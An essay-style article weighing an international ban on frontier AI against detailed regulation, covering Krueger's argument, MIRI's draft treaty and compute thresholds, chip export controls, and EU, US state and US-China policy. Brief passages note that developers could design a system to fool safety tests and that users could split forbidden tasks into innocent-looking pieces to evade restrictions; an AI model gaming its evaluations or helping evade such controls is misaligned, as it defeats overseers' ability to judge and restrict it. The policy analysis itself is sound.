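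The FDA also intervenes when a company wants to give a drug to people, whereas a dangerous AI system could do harm from inside the company that built it, before anyone sells it. Yudkowsky expected regulation to fall mainly on ordinary uses of AI, such as building houses or designing vaccines, which would hold back its benefits without stopping the dangerous research. He overstated how much regulators would block. He guessed, very tentatively, that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market, but people can now buy driverless rides in several American cities. His distinction between use and research still matters, because even a cautious regulator can prevent such a catastrophe only if it can stop companies from training a model.

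### Why a ban might be easier

Krueger (2026), in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, makes the fullest argument for a ban on these grounds. David Krueger is a computer scientist who spent six months helping to set up the UK AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024, according to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. By "stopping" he means a treaty under which countries dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. The argument for bans runs roughly as follows:

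1. Nobody can yet test reliably whether an advanced AI system is safe, so officials who approve some systems and refuse others need expertise that doesn't exist.
2. Officials who enforce a ban only have to find out whether somebody has the forbidden thing.
3. Every exception gives companies and rival governments something to lobby over, and a ban has fewer exceptions.
4. Inspectors can find chips and factories more easily than they can check what millions of chips are computing.
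5. A government of modest ability is therefore more likely to succeed in enforcing a ban than in enforcing detailed rules.

Krueger illustrates the first step with an agreement between the United States and China to allow only AI that passes safety tests. Each country would prefer tests that favour its own systems, and developers could design a system to fool any particular test. He also argues that if the tests are meant to stop companies from building systems that fail, people who call stopping unrealistic must either be confident that the systems will pass or not really intend to enforce the results.

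He considers how to verify a treaty that lets people use existing models but forbids further training. Companies could still make those models more powerful by giving them better tools, or use them to automate AI research. Inspectors could restrict what people ask the models to do, but users could break a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces.

He also compares how much warning the other side would get if a country broke the agreement. Misusing or adjusting an existing model might take days or even seconds, and training a more powerful one might take months. If the chips and factories no longer existed, rebuilding them would take years, which would leave time to negotiate and might avoid a war.

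Krueger sets politics aside because he thinks people should first decide what ought to happen and then try to achieve it. One critic objected that this favours his own proposal, because he ignores the politics of adopting a ban but not the political reasons countries would have for breaking detailed rules. Krueger answered that he was imagining a magic wand that could make governments adopt a policy but could not control how anyone behaved afterwards. That is a reasonable way to compare how easily governments could enforce two policies. But his argument, if correct, shows only that a ban would be easier to enforce, which is less than his essay's title claims.

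David Manheim, who works on AI policy, largely agreed with Krueger but thought he had started an unnecessary dispute. In *Treaties regulations and research can be complements*, Manheim argues that domestic law is the right tool against fraud and discrimination, while only a treaty can deal with a race between countries. Research would supply ways to measure AI systems, and regulation would force companies to use them. Krueger replied that he did not oppose regulation and thinks a halt would make it easier, because a country could then regulate as it liked without falling behind its rivals.

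Another reader thought Krueger was wrong about which policy would be harder. This reader wanted governments to require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, which independent experts would review. He expected a pause to push development into secret or rogue projects, whereas testing would keep it in companies that governments can see. He thought California could start requiring safety cases on its own and other places could follow. He also thought the United States and China were much more likely to both demand safe AI than to both give up advanced chips.

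In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, Krueger says he thinks people will trust a simple idea like "Stop AI" more than a technical scheme that only experts understand, and will dislike any plan that gives governments power over very powerful AI. He expects the public to move quickly from caring too little to act to being so alarmed that scrapping advanced chips seems moderate. One reader replied that almost nobody trusts the American government, so letting it abolish what looks like the economy's only growing industry would seem outrageous. Another thought the same distrust was a reason to prefer a ban, since "it takes less dexterity to wield a hammer than scalpel".

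### From technical research to a global halt

In December 2022, Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, still felt she had to argue that not building dangerous AI was worth considering (Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*). Within about a year, preventing such AI from being built had become the main aim of MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute.

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided that this assumption was wrong, and technical work on making such AI safe became the institute's main focus until about 2022 (MIRI (2025)). By late 2020, Soares had judged that its latest research programme had largely failed, but MIRI still placed more hope in research than in an international ban.

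The reaction to ChatGPT changed that comparison. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. That autumn the majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking the guests, including MIRI's new chief executive, how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI then made an international halt its main policy goal. As a fallback, it proposed that governments build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

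One reason MIRI preferred a halt over a licensing system was that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to continue, as it warned in a footnote to its announcement. Soares suggested that people work on enhancing human intelligence instead, partly because officials could more easily recognise success. This position is consistent with a low opinion of governments, since it requires officials to make as few difficult judgements as possible. But Soares's own best example of government failure was that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which suggests that the simplicity of a ban is not enough to make them adopt one.

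The campaign has since grown. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) mentions an article in The Hill urging the American government to lead a global halt, and a public debate that ended with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson endorsing a treaty against superintelligence.

### What exactly would be illegal?

MIRI's draft treaty shows how much detail a ban needs. The *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles and a full report of more than fifty pages. Governments would monitor training runs that use more than 10²² operations (individual calculations by chips) and forbid those that use more than 10²⁴. That limit is less than a tenth of what was used to train GPT-4, the first of about 30 models that companies had trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are worth about $500,000, would have to move them to a monitored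 site.

These limits fit together fairly well. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would reach the monitoring threshold in

10²² ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds,

or 18 days, and would need almost five years to reach the forbidden level. But 20 hidden groups of 16, costing about $10 million in total, could reach it in three months if somebody found an efficient way to link them. The reader who favoured safety cases raised this problem of decentralised training.

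Progress in software would also weaken a fixed limit. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations could do what now takes 10²⁴. The draft therefore lets officials change the thresholds, and restricts research on more efficient training, better chips and decentralised training. It is harder to define which research is covered, and the same reader asked where anyone would draw the line between general algorithms, hardware and computational neuroscience. American officials have had similar trouble separating dangerous gain-of-function experiments from ordinary microbiology.

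*What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that countries can start negotiating before they have settled such details. That seems right, since diplomats often leave definitions until late. But inspectors would eventually need the definitions, so enforcing a ban would take much of the expertise its supporters hope to do without. The treaty would also need AISI-style testers, because it provides for secure tests of new models to keep the limits up to date.

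### Rules that backfire

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) uses public choice theory to argue that governments are poorly suited to preventing extinction from AI. In his view, politicians have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, and they have much stronger reasons to favour organised groups and build weapons. At a Senate hearing in 2023, one senator quoted Sam Altman's warning about humanity's survival and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs, while another asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks.

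His main example is America's National Environmental Policy Act of 1970. Environmentalists got the law they wanted, which requires officials to study a project's effects before approving it. It now delays solar and wind farms, while many oil and gas projects have exemptions. A critic favoured specific rules over regulation in general, but Tabarrok replied that the environmentalists' demands had been specific too.

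Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI 2027 forecaster, replied that supporters of regulation already knew that rules often misfire, but thought "we have to try" because a world without any rules for advanced AI was in even more danger. He considered regulatory capture the most likely outcome, and had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with the rules that companies and politicians were discussing. At a minimum, he wanted companies to disclose what their internal systems could do and publish their reasons for thinking them safe. He thought a pause would be harder for companies to capture than more nuanced rules, but he did not expect one because "the corporations are too powerful". By July 2026 he had gone further, and he and his co-authors were calling for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

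Tabarrok's example supports Kokotajlo more than it supports leaving AI alone. The environmental law works through studies, permits and exemptions, which give organised groups many chances to intervene, while a ban would give them fewer. Tabarrok's point about nuclear technology is harder to answer. Governments tightly restricted civilian nuclear power while they built thousands of bombs, so they might also ban private AI and continue their own military work. A ban that exempted armies would not stop the race between countries.

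*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the LessWrong writer 1a3orn, tells four short stories about AI laws that go wrong. In one, a regulator won't approve a model that has trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, so a manager orders a safety researcher to work only on that problem and stop investigating abilities she thinks may be dangerous. In another, officials approve computing time for defence contractors but refuse it to a group studying how AI systems work. In the third, a licensing law wipes out freely available models and leaves a few companies in control of the economy. Krueger could accept these three criticisms, because they are about detailed rules. In the remaining story, a frightened United States bans AI almost completely, researchers move abroad, and within four years the same danger arises in countries less concerned about safety. That is a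 good argument against a ban by one country, and it is why Krueger and MIRI want a treaty.

Enforcing a ban has its own dangers. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve large training runs, each country would need an agency to police research, and as a last resort governments could use cyberattacks or military force against a site developing superintelligence. Ngo wrote in a comment on Tabarrok's post that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people had a significant chance of causing catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. He thought someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% could reasonably reject such rules, even though someone who puts it at 80% would accept them. Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarian rule, supported a pause partly because he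 feared that AI itself would make such rule more likely.

A pause would also have an invisible graveyard, made up of people whom AI would have saved without the delay. Matthew Barnett, another participant, pointed out that about 0.7% of the world's people, roughly 56 million, die each year. If advanced AI would end all these deaths, a one-year pause is worthwhile for people now alive only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold is 0.07 points. Kokotajlo thought that a year's pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett doubted that anyone had explained how. Rationalists who condemn the FDA's delays can consistently support a pause on AI only if they believe something like Kokotajlo's estimate.

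### CFCs and germ weapons

Supporters of a treaty point to earlier bans. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention, among others, but warns his audience not to regard his own proposal as normal.

The Montreal Protocol first limited production of CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and governments tightened it into a full phase-out as substitutes became available. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world stopped making nearly all of these chemicals. When factories in eastern China secretly began using one of them again, scientists noticed it in air samples from as far away as Hawaii, and emissions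 fell after the discovery became public in 2018.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, was much simpler. It banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then secretly expanded a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

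A simple rule did not help when nobody could tell who was breaking it. A large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory because it needs a lot of electricity and specialised chips that very few companies make. An improved training method is much easier to hide. The comparison is therefore a better argument for controlling chips than for restricting research.

### Export controls on chips

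American controls on selling chips to China have been a test of such a prohibition since October 2022. The first version limited the speed of the chips and of the connections between them. The government then changed the controls repeatedly.

| Date | American decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above set speeds | Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections |
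| October 2023 | Tighter limits on computing power | Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit them |
| January 2025 | Limits on sales to most of the world | The Trump administration dropped them in May |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | The administration allowed sales again that summer, for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the faster H200, for a 25% share | Nvidia resumed sales of advanced chips to China |
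| November 2026 | Licences for exports to five more countries | Too early to tell |

The latest change addresses a gap described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in other countries. ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that exporters now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The administration was divided over selling chips abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

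Two days after the announcement, Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping even the chips it had licences for, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter. Officials were also asking whether anyone had enforced the earlier rules properly. According to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the treasury secretary wanted to know who at Nvidia had overseen compliance, and a Republican senator wanted the commerce secretary to testify.

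Krueger could fairly answer that these problems come from detailed rules. Nvidia designed chips to fit just under each limit, which it couldn't have done if the United States had forbidden all AI chips. But the reversals of 2025 count against the idea that a ban leaves little to lobby over, since a company facing one large prohibition can put all its effort into getting rid of it instead of arguing over a hundred small rules. The controls do show that the American government will restrict one of its richest firms, at least when the customer is a rival.

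### Laws in Europe and America

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, contains both bans and detailed rules. Its bans on eight practices, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour, took effect on schedule in February 2025. The detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, were due in August 2026. But the technical standards supporting them were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the requirements until as late as December 2027.

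This fits the claim that governments handle bans better, with two qualifications. The Commission needed about 140 pages of guidance to explain the eight bans, and published it two days after they took effect. The bans were also easy because few European companies depended on the practices they covered. Sandberg similarly said that other bans were easy because hardly anybody wanted what they prohibited.

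American states have done the opposite, passing disclosure rules and avoiding bans. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and let the state sue over serious harm. He signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden companies to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but the governor had that prohibition removed before the act became final. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the final act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California allows 15 days for such reports. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits,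 which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A fine of $1 million is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold for New York's law. But these laws require companies to disclose much of what Kokotajlo asked for as a minimum, and Illinois's auditors may learn how to judge a safety case. Three legislatures were also able to pass them. Even if a ban is easier to enforce, it can be harder to enact, as it was in New York, and Krueger set that problem aside.

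### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In 2021 Yudkowsky treated Cold War cooperation as the most that rival governments could achieve together. The United States and the Soviet Union had installed a direct line between their leaders and avoided steps that might lead to nuclear war. He called this "lost social technology" and doubted that the American and Russian governments could still set up such a line if they didn't already have one.

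The United States and China have since come closer to that limit than he expected. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. MIRI's draft path to a treaty includes similar secure channels in its second stage, before any limits on training. In October MIRI also published a memo collecting Chinese statements since 2017 that suggest a willingness to cooperate.

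The next meeting produced little that either side could enforce. President Trump travelled to China in the same week that his officials tightened the chip controls. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) adds that the treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that no written statement included it. Neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centres, as MIRI's treaty would require.
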